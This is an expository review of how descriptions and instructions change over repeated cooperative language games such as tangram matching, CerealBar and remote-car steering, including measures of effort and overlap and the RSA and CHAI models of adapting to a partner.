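# How Instructions Change with Experience: Evidence from Cooperative Language Games Played by People and AI Systems

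## Cooperative language games and how language change is measured

Cooperative language games are experimental tasks in which two players share a goal and need language to reach it, because each can see or do something the other cannot. Psychologists have used them since the 1960s to study how people come to understand one another, and computer scientists now also use them to train and test AI systems that work with people. When players repeat a game, their language changes in ways that researchers can measure.

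Instructions can become shorter or longer as players gain experience. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had pairs of students identify odd geometric figures for each other over six rounds. The average number of words the describing player used for each figure fell from 41 to 8. In *Analysis of Language Change in Collaborative Instruction Following*, Effenberger, Yan and colleagues (2021) studied a community of players who directed one another around a virtual landscape to collect cards. Over four months, their average instruction grew from about 12 words to about 14. Both groups were getting better at their task, so why did the length of their messages change in opposite directions?

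The kind of game is the most obvious explanation, but any account has to separate its effect from those of other differences between the two studies. The students stayed with one partner for about 25 minutes, spoke aloud, and talked about shapes that have no names. The card collectors changed partners from game to game, wrote their instructions, and referred to things everyone can already name, such as red squares and yellow hearts.

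### Reference games and instruction games

In a reference game, one player, the director, describes an item so that the other, the matcher, can pick it out of a set. The items are often tangrams, figures made by arranging the same seven simple shapes in different ways. A director might see one marked on a screen and say that it looks like a person ice skating. The matcher has the same figures in a different order and picks the one that seems to fit. In the repeated version, each figure comes up in every round, so researchers can compare successive descriptions of the same figure.

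In an instruction game, one player, the instructor, tells the other, the follower, what to do, and the follower's actions change a situation that both share. *Executing Instructions in Situated Collaborative Interactions* (Suhr, Yan and colleagues, 2019) introduced one such game, a card game called CerealBar. The players score a point when the cards they have selected form a set of three that differ in colour, shape and number. The instructor sees the whole landscape but can take only a few steps per turn, while the follower can take more steps but sees only what lies ahead. So the instructor plans and writes instructions such as "turn left and head toward the yellow hearts". A completed set disappears and new cards appear elsewhere, so the next instruction starts from a different situation.

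A director's message only has to single out one item, but an instructor decides how much to ask for at once, such as one card, or two cards and a good position for the next turn.

### Common ground and joint effort

What partners learn about each other's language becomes part of their common ground. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define common ground as mutual knowledge, mutual beliefs and mutual assumptions. Two players may each privately think of a figure as a skater, but the name becomes part of their common ground only once each can also assume that the other knows it. In a repeated game, most new common ground comes from earlier rounds.

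Both partners work to agree on a description. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, one director called a figure "the rabbit". The matcher made a doubtful noise, the director added that the rabbit was asleep, with ears and a head pointing down, and the matcher said okay. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed that partners minimise their combined work, from the first words until both accept that the matcher has understood, and called this the principle of least collaborative effort. A director who is short of time, or who cannot guess what the matcher will recognise, may save work overall by offering a rough description and letting the matcher ask for more. Older theories held that a speaker looks for the shortest phrase that will single out the item, and on that view "the rabbit" was a failed attempt.

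The partners aim to understand each other only "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", which is strict when someone needs directions to a house and loose in small talk at a party.

In a reference game, the principle predicts that messages get shorter. A pair that has accepted a description can start from it in the next round, and because the message still has only one item to single out, less work means fewer words. Effenberger and colleagues point out that an instructor can also use this common ground to ask for more in one message, knowing that the follower will cope. Wanting to use fewer words and wanting to get more done therefore have opposite effects on message length.

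### Conventions

In these games, a convention is a way of saying something that partners have settled on and expect each other to understand, though another would have worked as well. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969). Lewis started from coordination problems, situations where people benefit from matching their actions and can do so in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together and can go to Luigi's or Fabio's. Each gets a payoff of 1 if both choose the same restaurant and 0 otherwise.

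On Lewis's analysis, a regular way of handling such a recurring situation is a convention if five conditions hold and are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that the others know it, and so on. First, everyone conforms to it. Second, everyone expects the others to conform. Third, everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible outcomes. Fourth, everyone prefers that all conform, provided that at least all but one do. Fifth, everyone would have preferred that all conform to some incompatible alternative, provided that at least all but one conformed to that instead.

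The names that partners give to tangrams fit this well. In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's transcripts, speakers described the same figure as an ice skater, a ballerina, a person leaning left with a tail, and a person with a leg sticking out behind. Any of these could work, but one pair keeps using "the ice skater" because the director expects the matcher to remember it and the matcher expects the director to use it again.

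Philosophers have attacked nearly every clause of the analysis, and one objection bears directly on language games. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman, and separately Cailin O'Connor, argue that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending for instance on how likely a solution was to emerge. That seems right for tangrams, where a pair could settle on "ice skater" or "ballerina" but is unlikely to settle on "teapot". It seems even more right for a card with a red square on it, where a pair has much less to agree on because English speakers already know what to call it before the game begins.

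Researchers also disagree about what "convention" means. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, reserve the word for meanings that a whole language community knows, and call a temporary agreement between two partners a "conceptual pact". Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, speak of "ad hoc conventions", which they test for by checking whether a pair has converged on descriptions that are accurate, stable and different from the ones it began with.

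### Accuracy and words per item

Accuracy is the share of items that the matcher picks correctly. A matcher who guesses among twelve figures is right about 8% of the time. Instruction games use a score instead, such as the number of card sets collected. Accuracy alone may show little of what pairs learn. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's pairs made errors on only 2% of placements, which left almost no room for improvement. Their learning showed in how much they had to say.

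Words per item is the usual proxy for utterance cost, the effort of producing a message. It should be read together with accuracy, because cutting a description from twenty words to five is no improvement if the matcher can no longer tell which item the director means. Zeng and colleagues also count turns, since a short description can lead to a long exchange of questions, which also takes effort.

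Word counts are hard to compare between studies. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted all the words a director spoke about a figure, including phrases such as "the fourth one's" that gave its position. Hawkins and colleagues removed everything that did not describe the figure, including "ok" and "good job". Their players also typed instead of speaking, and used fewer words from the start. The direction of change within one study is therefore safer evidence than a difference between studies, such as 41 words in one and 20 in another.

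Word count is a rough proxy for effort even among people, and a worse one for AI players. Clark and Brennan list eleven sources of effort in communication. The speaker has to work out what to say and produce it, the listener has to take it in and understand it, and both have to deal with things like delays and misunderstandings. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, note that unlike people, language models have no natural pressure to be brief. Shorter messages from a model therefore save the human reader effort, but don't necessarily reduce the model's own.

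### Lexical overlap

Lexical overlap is the share of words that recur from one description of an item to the next. It is meant to measure stability, and researchers calculate it in at least two ways that can give very different numbers.

Jones and colleagues measure the overlap between an earlier description and a new one with the Jaccard index, |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of words in the two descriptions. This is the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Zeng and colleagues count only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives and the like) and divide the number shared by the length of the new description alone, which gives the share of the new description that recurs from the old one.

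Suppose a director first describes a figure as "tall bird, long beak, folded wings, facing left", using eight different content words. The table gives both measures for four possible descriptions in the next round.

| New description | Shared words | Distinct words in total | Jaccard index | Share of new description that recurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sleepy bird, long beak" | 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
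| "long beak" | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| the same eight words again | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "heron" | 0 | 9 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The two measures rank the first two rows in opposite orders. "Long beak" introduces no new words, so all of it recurs, yet its Jaccard index is the lower of the two because six of the old words have gone. In general, when a director only cuts words, the Jaccard index equals the new length divided by the old length. The index therefore combines reuse with shortening, and a pair that shortens its descriptions quickly will look less stable than it is. In practice the two measures often agree, and Zeng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.87 between them in their own data. Still, if one study reports an overlap of 0.4 and another reports 0.6, the difference may be due only to the formulas they used.

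In the third row, both measures reach their maximum even though the director has become no more efficient, so Zeng and colleagues interpret overlap only alongside length. In the last row, "heron" may be an excellent name for the figure and close in meaning to the earlier description, but it shares no word with it. *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025) therefore also measures similarity in meaning, by turning each description into a list of numbers (an embedding) and comparing the lists, and treats the Jaccard index as the stricter test.

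How to interpret overlap also depends on whose words are repeated. Players in Jones and colleagues' experiment swapped roles every turn, so overlap there can reflect one partner taking up the other's wording. In Zeng and colleagues' game, one player directs throughout, so high overlap may only mean that the director repeats their own wording.

### Effort per goal

Effort per goal is the number of words or instructions that players use for each thing they achieve. It gives no more information than words per item in a reference game with one item per message, but the two measures can differ in an instruction game.

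Effenberger and colleagues report both words per card and instructions per card for CerealBar, because the two can change in different directions. An instructor might begin with "go forward and pick up the red square", which uses eight words for one card. Some games later, the same instructor might write "get the red square, then turn left for the green stars behind the tree", which uses fourteen words for two cards. The message is 75% longer, but words per card have fallen from eight to seven and instructions per card from one to a half. If the second message had been twenty words long, instructions per card would still have fallen to a half, but words per card would have risen to ten.

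### What games make possible and what they leave out

In a game, unlike in ordinary conversation, the experimenter knows which figure the director means and can mark the matcher's choice right or wrong. *Dialogue Games for Benchmarking Language Understanding* (2023) gives this as a reason to test AI systems with games too, since a game has a goal state fixed in advance and a score for reaching it.

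The experimenter also controls what the players find out, and when. Hawkins and colleagues ran their tangram game in two versions. In the looser version, players could return to earlier figures or mention several in one message, so it was often unclear which words belonged to which figure. In the stricter version, the screen showed the director one target at a time, and after each choice the director saw what the matcher had clicked and the matcher saw the right answer. Hawkins and colleagues based their analysis on the stricter version. CerealBar addresses the similar problem of matching actions to instructions by making followers mark each instruction as finished before they see the next. Its successor *CB2* (2023) keeps that rule, so every step a follower takes belongs to a known instruction.

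The drawback of this control is that followers in CerealBar cannot write back. A follower who finds an instruction unclear has to guess, and the questions and corrections that Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs considered central to the process never happen. Typing also changes how people give instructions. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs discuss an experiment by Philip Cohen in which people explained to a partner how to assemble a water pump. Those on the telephone were more likely than those at a keyboard to check that the partner had found the right part before going on.

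Players in these games also know what counts as success and are motivated to achieve it. Outside the games, people often let a half-understood remark pass, or pretend to follow because asking would be awkward. Rank also affects whether people ask for clarification. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs cite a study of job interviews by Ragan (1983) in which interviewers often stopped to clear something up and applicants never did.

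## Tangram matching: descriptions get shorter

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people shorten a description when they use it again with the same partner. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer asked people to describe four abstract drawings so that a partner could put a second set in the same order. The same few drawings came up many times. One person first described a drawing as "an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand", then as "the inverted martini glass", then "the martini glass", and finally "the martini".

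In *Changing Ideas about Reference*, Clark and Bangerter (2004) contrast this result with David Olson's 1970 theory, a version of the older view that speakers look for the shortest phrase that will identify the object. By that theory, the speaker should have needed the wire stand every time, because the other drawings in this task stayed the same.

In an experiment Krauss and Weinheimer reported in 1966, some speakers had a partner who responded as they talked, with remarks such as "uh-huh" and "which one?". Others spoke into a tape recorder for partners who would listen later. Descriptions fell from an average of ten words to two with a responsive partner, but did not get shorter with the tape recorder. Practice at describing the drawings was therefore not enough to make people brief. Hawkins and colleagues cite experiments from 1977 and 1992 that also tied shortening to signs that the listener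 had understood.

### One figure over six rounds

The 1986 experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs was a larger version of the same task, with twelve tangrams instead of four drawings. Both partners were ordinary participants, whereas Krauss and Weinheimer's listener had worked for the experimenters. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat at tables with a screen between partners, and could talk as much as they liked while the matcher put the figures in the director's order.

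The words of one director for one figure show how a sentence becomes a name.

| Round | Description |
|---|---|
| 1 | "a person who's ice skating, except they're sticking two arms out in front" |
| 2 | "the person ice skating that has two arms?" |
| 3 | "the person ice skating, with two arms" |
| 4 to 6 | "the ice skater" |

In the first round the director says what the figure looks like. From the second round on, the director says "the person," referring to the skater as something both partners already know about, though the rising tone in round two still lets the matcher object. The director stops mentioning the arms in round four, and the description doesn't change after that. The averages for all pairs follow a similar pattern, with descriptions shortening most between the first and second rounds and hardly at all by the sixth.

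This example is unusually smooth because the director needed only one turn in each round. Directors averaged 3.7 turns per figure in the first round and about one in the last. Much of the early talk went into reaching agreement. Simple exchanges, in which the director named the figure and the matcher said something like "okay", made up 18% of the total in round one, 55% in round two and 84% in round six. Directors corrected themselves 85 times in the first round and six times in the last. So a good deal of the fall from 41 words per figure to 8 came from fewer turns and self-corrections, rather than from shorter names.

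Tangrams have no ready-made names, but people also shorten their descriptions of familiar things. *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), which mainly tests AI models as listeners, includes 80 conversations in which pairs of people matched photographs of thirteen baskets and thirteen dogs. Over four rounds, the directors' average fell from 40 words to 15 for baskets and from 46 to 14 for dogs. The matchers' average fell from about 15 words to 4 for baskets and from 16 to 3 for dogs. Pairs have room to shorten, then, when they lack a ready phrase for one item among the alternatives. This can happen even with familiar objects, since the word "dog" doesn't help to tell thirteen dogs apart.

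### Which words disappear

Eight pairs are too few to show in detail which words people drop and which they keep. Hawkins and colleagues repeated the experiment online with the same twelve figures. Their main analysis covers 83 pairs who played the stricter version, with feedback after each choice. Players came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and chatted by text. Each pair played six blocks of twelve trials, with each figure as the target once per block. The matcher could click on a figure only after the director had sent a message, but otherwise both could write as much as they wanted. Hawkins and colleagues left out eight pairs who seemed to be guessing or rushing.

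As descriptions got shorter, people dropped a larger share of pronouns, conjunctions, and determiners than of nouns. Hawkins and colleagues calculated the decline for each part of speech as (n₁ − n₆) / n₁, where n₁ and n₆ are the number of such words in the first and sixth blocks. Pronouns such as "it" declined by 94%, conjunctions such as "and" by 93%, and determiners such as "the" and "a" by 91%, but nouns such as "dancer" and "rabbit" declined by only 59%. Random loss would not produce this gap, because if every word were equally likely to drop out each time, all parts of speech would decline at about the same rate.

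Many of the small grammatical words that directors dropped, such as "of" and "with", had connected one phrase to another. For example, a director who stops mentioning the skater's two arms no longer needs "with". This suggests that directors were leaving out whole phrases, not just the small words.

To decide between these accounts, Hawkins and colleagues measured how closely the dropped words were connected in the grammar of the original description. They used a dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it modifies or completes. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. In "a skater with two arms", both "a" and "with" link to "skater", "arms" links to "with", and "two" links to "arms". If the director drops "with two arms", the distances among those three words are 1, 1 and 2, an average of 1.3. If the director instead drops "a", "with"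 and "two", which leaves "skater arms", the distances are 2, 2 and 4, an average of 2.7. A low average means that the director is dropping words together, as phrases.

The average in the real descriptions was 2.77. When Hawkins and colleagues removed the same number of words at random, a hundred times, the averages were between 2.90 and 2.99. When they removed the small grammatical words first, the averages were between 3.03 and 3.08. The differences are small, and parsing software is unreliable on sentence fragments, so the result suggests only a tendency to drop whole phrases. It held in every block, however, and the telegram account fits the real descriptions even less well than random removal does. Hawkins and colleagues also cite J. M. Carroll, who re-examined Krauss and Weinheimer's 1964 transcripts in 1980 and found that the short name at the end had often been the main noun of the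 first description, where other words qualified it.

Which words directors keep depends partly on the other figures. Hawkins and colleagues counted how many of the twelve figures each director had used a word for in the first block. That might be one figure for "rabbit" and all twelve for "the". The fewer the figures, the more likely the word was to last to the end. The most distinctive word in a first description was still in use in the last block 24% to 31% of the time, compared with 2.5% to 6.6% for a word picked at random from the same description. This makes sense if directors keep the words that help the matcher choose, since "arms" helps little when half the figures have arms.

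As directors shortened their descriptions, they also changed some of the words. Only 57% of the words in the final descriptions had appeared in the first ones. Some of the others were close in meaning to earlier words, such as "leg" where the director had first written "foot". Others were new. For example, one pair started using the name "portrait" only in the third block.

### Why directors use fewer words

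The share of matchers who sent at least one message fell from 75% in the first block to 4% in the last. About half of their messages contained a question mark, as in "is it standing?", and others repeated the director's label or suggested a different one. These messages made no clear difference to accuracy. In the first block, matchers were wrong on 20% of trials when they had written something and on 23% when they had not, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Matchers may have asked mostly about the harder figures, which would hide any benefit.

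Hawkins and colleagues also tested whether directors learned from the matcher's choices. They compared the length of each description with that of the same director's description of the same figure one block earlier, using log(nₜ / nₜ₋₁), where nₜ is the number of words in the new description and nₜ₋₁ the number in the old one. The value is negative when the description gets shorter. Descriptions shrank more after the matcher had chosen correctly than after an error.

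Directors responded to an error a block later, when the same figure appeared again. On the trial right after the error, when the target was a different figure, they used slightly fewer words than they had just before. If the error had made them more careful in general, that description should have been longer. A small drop is what one would expect if the error had no general effect, because harder figures take more words and the figure after an error is usually easier.

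Hawkins and colleagues did not plan this analysis in advance or control which descriptions led to errors, so it cannot prove on its own that errors cause directors to keep words they would otherwise drop. But Krauss and Weinheimer did control the feedback, and their speakers stopped shortening their descriptions when they received none. Practice alone would not explain either result.

Another possible explanation for spoken games is that directors keep talking until the matcher interrupts. A matcher who already knows the figures will interrupt sooner, so descriptions would get shorter even if the director didn't plan it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because descriptions also got shorter in Hawkins and colleagues' study, where directors typed messages that arrived all at once and could not be interrupted.

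In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiment, matchers had fewer figures left to choose from after each placement, and the last one hardly needed a description. Descriptions therefore got shorter within each round as well as from one round to the next. Directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive position in round one, 1.0 fewer in round two and 0.4 fewer in round six. If the number of alternatives were all that mattered, as in Olson's theory, the decline within a round should have been as steep in round six as in round one.

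Descriptions shortened less within round six partly because they were already short, but the proportional drop was smaller too. Given averages of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth, those slopes imply that descriptions shrank by about three quarters during the first round and by less than half during the sixth. By then the pairs had names for the figures, and the number of figures remaining had less effect on how they used them.

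### Different names in different pairs

Hawkins and colleagues had 83 pairs describe the same figures, so they could also test whether different pairs' names for the figures diverge over time. They turned each content word into an embedding, here a list of 300 numbers, and averaged the embeddings in each description. They measured the similarity of two descriptions as the cosine of the angle between their averages u and v, or u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), which equals 1 when the averages point in the same direction.

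As the game went on, successive descriptions within a pair became more similar, while different pairs' descriptions of the same figure became less similar, quickly at first and then more slowly. Early descriptions tend to mention several features, so those from different pairs overlap. One director began with "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" and ended with "choir singer". Another could have started with similar words and kept the part about the arms instead. For one figure, a fair number of pairs settled on "ghost", "flying" or "angel", while many others ended up with a name of their own.

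Part of this divergence could come from the method, because averaging many words tends to make long descriptions look alike whatever they are about. To check, Hawkins and colleagues shuffled each director's words among the twelve figures, which kept the lengths but destroyed the meanings. The real descriptions were more similar across pairs than the shuffled ones in every block. In the first block, however, the real similarity was 0.774 and the shuffled values were between 0.754 and 0.764, so the size of the divergence is hard to judge from this measure. A separate analysis, which compared the words themselves instead of lists of numbers, also found that pairs repeated their own words and differed from each other on all twelve figures.

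It is less clear why one pair settles on "ghost" and another on "angel". Directors may prefer one name from the start and add extra detail until they are sure the matcher understands. Or they may have no strong preference, try a name, and keep it if it works, as several formal models of convention assume. Hawkins and colleagues could rule out only that everyone strongly prefers the same name. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to find out before the game what directors would call each figure.

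Once two partners have agreed on a name, they may keep it even when a shorter one would do. Clark and Bangerter describe an experiment in which some pairs had pictures of three shoes and learned to call one "the dress shoe". When the other two shoes were gone, most still said "the dress shoe", although "the shoe" would have been enough. They tended to drop the name with a new partner, a change that Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) also studied. A name can work even when the partners disagree about what they see. One pair never agreed on what a figure looked like, so the director called it "your monk and my machine gun" from then on.

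### Steering a remote-control car

Tangrams are distinctive objects, which may be why pairs end up with names for them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that people might need more verbs and prepositions if the items were events. In *Joint Acquisition of Path and Manner Action Description*, Shah and Shalin (2020) tried something similar, replacing the twelve figures with six manoeuvres of a remote-control car.

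The instructor watched silent videos of the manoeuvres and told the follower, who held the controls, how to carry them out. They could not see each other, and the instructor could not see the room where the car was. After each attempt the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect", and the pair repeated the manoeuvre until they got it right. Then the car went back to a white X in the middle of the room. Pairs worked through all six manoeuvres six times. Shah and Shalin recruited 25 pairs but could use data from only 11, partly because some did not finish within two hours.

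Words, turns and errors all fell, mostly between the first round and the second. The most striking pair took 387 turns in round one and 12 in round six, two for each manoeuvre. Pairs also invented names. For a manoeuvre that ended on a paper circle, one instructor first gave a long explanation about going "in a curve, like a right curve" and staying clear of a basketball and some cones. By round six the instruction was "the J and you end on the white um circle". As with the tangrams, names differed between pairs, and another pair called the same manoeuvre "drawing that nine".

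The fall in word counts may overstate how much the instructions shortened. The counts include everything the partners said during failed attempts, so a pair that made fewer mistakes would use fewer words even if its instructions stayed the same length. Followers were also getting better at driving the car, which they had practiced for only 15 minutes beforehand. The experiment had no condition without feedback, so it cannot separate these effects as Krauss and Weinheimer's could. The invented names are better evidence that the instructions themselves had changed.

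Shah and Shalin mainly wanted to know whether descriptions of different kinds of action shorten in the same way. Some of their manoeuvres were defined by the car's path, such as stopping with one tyre on the paper circle. Others were defined by manner, such as tapping a wall so lightly that it made no sound. English often has a single verb for a manner of moving, like "tap", but describing a path usually takes a preposition and an object, as in "around the cones". By the last round, pairs used about 6% of their original number of words for path manoeuvres and 12% for manner manoeuvres.

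Shah and Shalin found that the mix of words changed for path manoeuvres and for those that combined path and manner, but not for manner manoeuvres. Where it changed, verbs and tentative words took up a smaller share. Adjectives took up a larger share for path manoeuvres, which Shah and Shalin read as a sign that people kept referring to objects in the room. "The J" replaced the description of the route, but the instructor still had to say where it ended. Descriptions of manner manoeuvres had less to cut because they were shorter to begin with, at about 650 words in the first round compared with 900 for path manoeuvres. Manner manoeuvres also had no separate stages that a name like "the J" could combine. The difference between path and manner may therefore depend on whether an action has several parts or only one.

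People can therefore shorten instructions for actions much as they shorten descriptions of shapes, at least when the actions recur. The six manoeuvres were the same in every round, and each began from the same white X. By round six, the instructor mostly had to tell the follower which familiar manoeuvre came next, which is close to what a director does with tangrams. Shah and Shalin expected little of the wording to carry over to a different room, where pairs would navigate by different objects.

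## How partners learn each other's words, and what carries over to new partners

Krauss and Weinheimer's speakers shortened their descriptions only when a partner responded, which suggests that they were learning from the responses. When a matcher picks the right figure, the director learns that the words worked, at least for that matcher. Psychologists have built this idea into a formal model that predicts when a director should risk a short name and whether to keep using it with a new partner.

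### Weighing clarity against effort

The model starts from the Rational Speech Act framework (RSA), which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012. An RSA speaker imagines how a listener would interpret each possible message, and weighs the chance of being understood against utterance cost. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, write the score of a message as

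U(u; o) = (1 − w) · log L₀(o | u) − w · c(u)

Here u is the message, o is the object the speaker has in mind, and c(u) is the effort the message takes, usually measured by its number of words. L₀(o | u) is the probability that the imagined listener picks o after hearing u. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how much the speaker cares about saving effort. The logarithm of this probability is 0 when the listener is certain to pick the right object and falls without limit as the probability approaches 0. A message that points the listener to the wrong object is therefore much worse than one that leaves the listener guessing.

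The imagined listener knows only which objects a message is true of, and picks one of them at random. If "skater" fits three of twelve figures, the probability of picking a given figure, L₀, is 1/3 for each of the three and 0 for the rest. Adding "with two arms out" might leave only one figure, which raises its L₀ to 1 but makes the message four words longer.

RSA speakers don't always choose the message with the highest score. They choose each message with probability

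S(u | o) ∝ exp(α · U(u; o))

where ∝ means "in proportion to", so that the probabilities of all the available messages add up to 1. The number α sets how closely the speaker follows the scores. At 0 the speaker picks at random, and at high values the speaker nearly always picks the best message.

This basic version assumes that both partners already know what every word means, so, like Olson's theory, it cannot explain why descriptions get shorter while the figures stay the same.

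### Uncertainty about a partner's words

Hawkins and colleagues solve this by making the speaker unsure what words mean to the partner. Their model is called CHAI, for Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference. (Robert Hawkins also led the tangram study with 83 pairs.)

Let φₖ (phi) be the lexicon of partner k, a complete list of which objects each word applies to for that person. The director cannot look it up, but can give each possible lexicon a probability and average the score over all of them:

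S(u | o) ∝ exp(α · Σ P(φₖ) · U(u; o, φₖ))

The sum runs over every lexicon the partner might have. P(φₖ) is the probability the director assigns to lexicon φₖ, and U(u; o, φₖ) is the same score as before, with L₀ computed from φₖ.

After each trial the director revises these probabilities with Bayes' rule:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

Dₖ is the record of the target, the message and the partner's choice in each past trial with partner k. P(Dₖ | φₖ) is how probable those choices would be if φₖ were the partner's real lexicon. When the matcher hears "the skater" and picks the intended figure, lexicons in which "skater" fits that figure become more probable. Θ (theta) stands for how people in the wider community use words. P(Θ) is what the director believes about the community beforehand, and P(φₖ | Θ) is how likely a member of such a community is to have the lexicon φₖ. The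 matcher learns in the same way, from the words that the director chooses for each target. Older trials count for less, so an early misunderstanding has less effect as the game goes on.

To see whether this makes messages shorter, Hawkins and colleagues simulated pairs with two objects and four words, and let the director use one word or two. At the start, the director is 55% confident that the matcher takes a certain word to mean the target, and equally confident about a second word. Each word has a 45% chance of pointing to the wrong object, but the chance that both do is only about 20%. Roughly half the time, the two words contradict each other, and the model assumes that the matcher then ignores them and guesses. Guessing is less harmful than being misled, so at first the second word helps enough to justify a longer message. Each success makes the director more confident in both words,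 until one is enough. Over 1,000 simulated games, messages shrank from an average of about 1.5 words to about 1.

Another of their simulations offers one possible explanation for why one pair calls a figure "ghost" and another "angel". The simulated partners had two objects, two words and no preference for either word, so the director's first choice was random. If the matcher picked the right object, both partners kept that meaning for the word. They also inferred that the other word probably meant the other object, since if both words had meant the first object, the director would have been equally likely to use either. If the matcher picked the wrong object, the partners drew different conclusions from the trial, and the meaning they settled on depended on later choices. A pair can therefore settle on a name that neither partner preferred at the start, although the simulation doesn't show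 whether human pairs do so in this way.

### A worked example

The following example simplifies CHAI to one figure and two possible messages. The director scores each message as

score = 0.95 × expected log chance of being understood − 0.05 × number of words

One message is a ten-word description that the director knows will work 98% of the time. Its score is 0.95 × log 0.98 − 0.05 × 10, or −0.519. The other is a one-word label taken from that description. The director doesn't know how often the label alone would work with this partner, so she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Each time the partner understands a message containing the label, she counts a success for the label.

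With a uniform prior, the expected log chance after s successes in a row is −1/(s + 1). If one failure follows, it becomes −1/(s + 1) − 1/(s + 2). The last column of the table gives the probability that the director picks the label over the long description when α is 8, the value Hawkins and colleagues used in most of their simulations of single pairs.

| Experience with the label | Expected log chance | Score of the label | Probability of using it |
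|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.000 | −1.00 | 2% |
| 1 success | −0.500 | −0.525 | 49% |
| 2 successes | −0.333 | −0.367 | 77% |
| 2 successes, then 1 failure | −0.583 | −0.604 | 34% |

The label scores slightly below the long description after one success and above it after two. One failure then lowers the label's score to −0.604, and the long description again scores higher. A third success would have raised the label's score only to −0.288, so the failure changes the score more than another success would have. Similarly, the 83 tangram pairs shortened their descriptions less after an error.

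The director in this example takes more risks than real people do. With these weights, a label known to work 61% of the time scores the same as the long description. After two successes the director switches to a label that should work about 75% of the time, yet pairs in tangram experiments misplace only about 2% of figures. Real directors must care more about being understood than these weights imply, or begin with better guesses than a uniform prior. The example also gives the label full credit for every success of the ten-word description, even though the matcher may have relied on the other nine words. CHAI divides the credit more carefully, according to how probable the matcher's choice would be under each lexicon.

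### Changing partners

If directors learn what works with one person, they should use more words when a new partner takes over. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) tested this in *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* with 96 students in groups of three. A director and a first matcher arranged the twelve tangrams six times. Then a second matcher replaced the first for six more rounds with the same figures.

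The second matcher had spent the first half of the experiment in one of four conditions, with eight groups in each. Side participants sat silently about a metre from the director, where they could see the figures and hear everything. Others saw and heard the same things over a video link from the next room, and the director knew they were watching. In the third condition, the matcher sat behind the director and heard the conversation but couldn't see the figures. In the fourth, the matcher did an unrelated task elsewhere.

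The table compares the director's last round with the first matcher to the director's first round with the second matcher. A director who says "the stair climber" or "stair climber" treats the figure as already known, unlike one who says "someone who looks like they're climbing stairs".

| Second matcher's earlier role | Words per figure, last round with first matcher | Words per figure, first round with second matcher | Share of known-figure forms, before and after |
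|---|---|---|---|
| Silent side participant | 8.8 | 15.4 | 81% → 86% |
| Watched by video | 11.3 | 22.6 | 89% → 50% |
| Heard but could not see | 9.8 | 45.5 | 93% → 18% |
| Absent | 8.2 | 30.4 | 83% → 10% |

Directors with a completely new partner went from 8.2 words per figure back to 30.4. They had begun at 40.7 with their first partner, so their own practice shortened their first-round descriptions by about ten words. But from the second round on, descriptions for the new partner were at most three words shorter than at the same stage with the first. Directors could have shortened them further by announcing their labels, for example by saying "let's call this one the stair climber from now on", but Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark found no sign of this in the transcripts.

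Hearing the names without seeing the figures did not help matchers. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark compare it to overhearing that somebody looks like a bird, which doesn't let you recognise them in the street. Directors used even more words with matchers who had only heard the names than with those who had been absent, though the rounds took about as long (217 and 196 seconds respectively).

The difference between side participants and video watchers is harder to explain, because both had the same information and directors knew it. The first round took 70 seconds with a former side participant and 128 with a former video watcher. Directors trusted former side participants from the outset, since every director paired with one used a known-figure form for the first figure. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark argue that a side participant shares responsibility for understanding the conversation, while someone watching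 from another room has not taken on that responsibility. The director can also see the side participant following and can take silence as a sign that all is clear.

CHAI, as tested, cannot produce this difference because its director learns about a partner only from trials in which that partner chose an object, and neither the side participants nor the video watchers had chosen anything. Hawkins and colleagues accept that nods, questions and other signs of understanding should also count as evidence, but they left these out of their simulations.

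### What carries over

A director who meets a new partner could use what they have learned so far in three ways. With no pooling, the director keeps a separate record for each partner and starts from scratch with the new one. With complete pooling, the director keeps one record for everybody. CHAI uses partial pooling, in which experience with earlier partners counts, but less than experience with the current one.

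Suppose a label in the worked example has succeeded six times with the first partner. Under complete pooling, it scores −0.186 with the second partner, and the director uses it at once. Under no pooling, its score returns to −1.00. If the director counts those six successes as one success with the new partner, the label scores −0.525. The director still uses the long description first, but a single success with the new partner is enough to make the label score higher.

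CHAI does not fix this exchange rate in advance. It works out what all the partners so far imply about the community:

P(Θ | D) = ∫ P(φ, Θ | D) dφ

D is the record of trials with every partner, and φ is the set of all their lexicons. Integrating over every combination of lexicons the partners might have leaves a belief about Θ alone. A label that worked with one partner may have been that person's quirk, but once several partners have understood it, it is more likely that people in this community generally do. The model therefore predicts a long description at the first change of partner and shorter ones at later changes.

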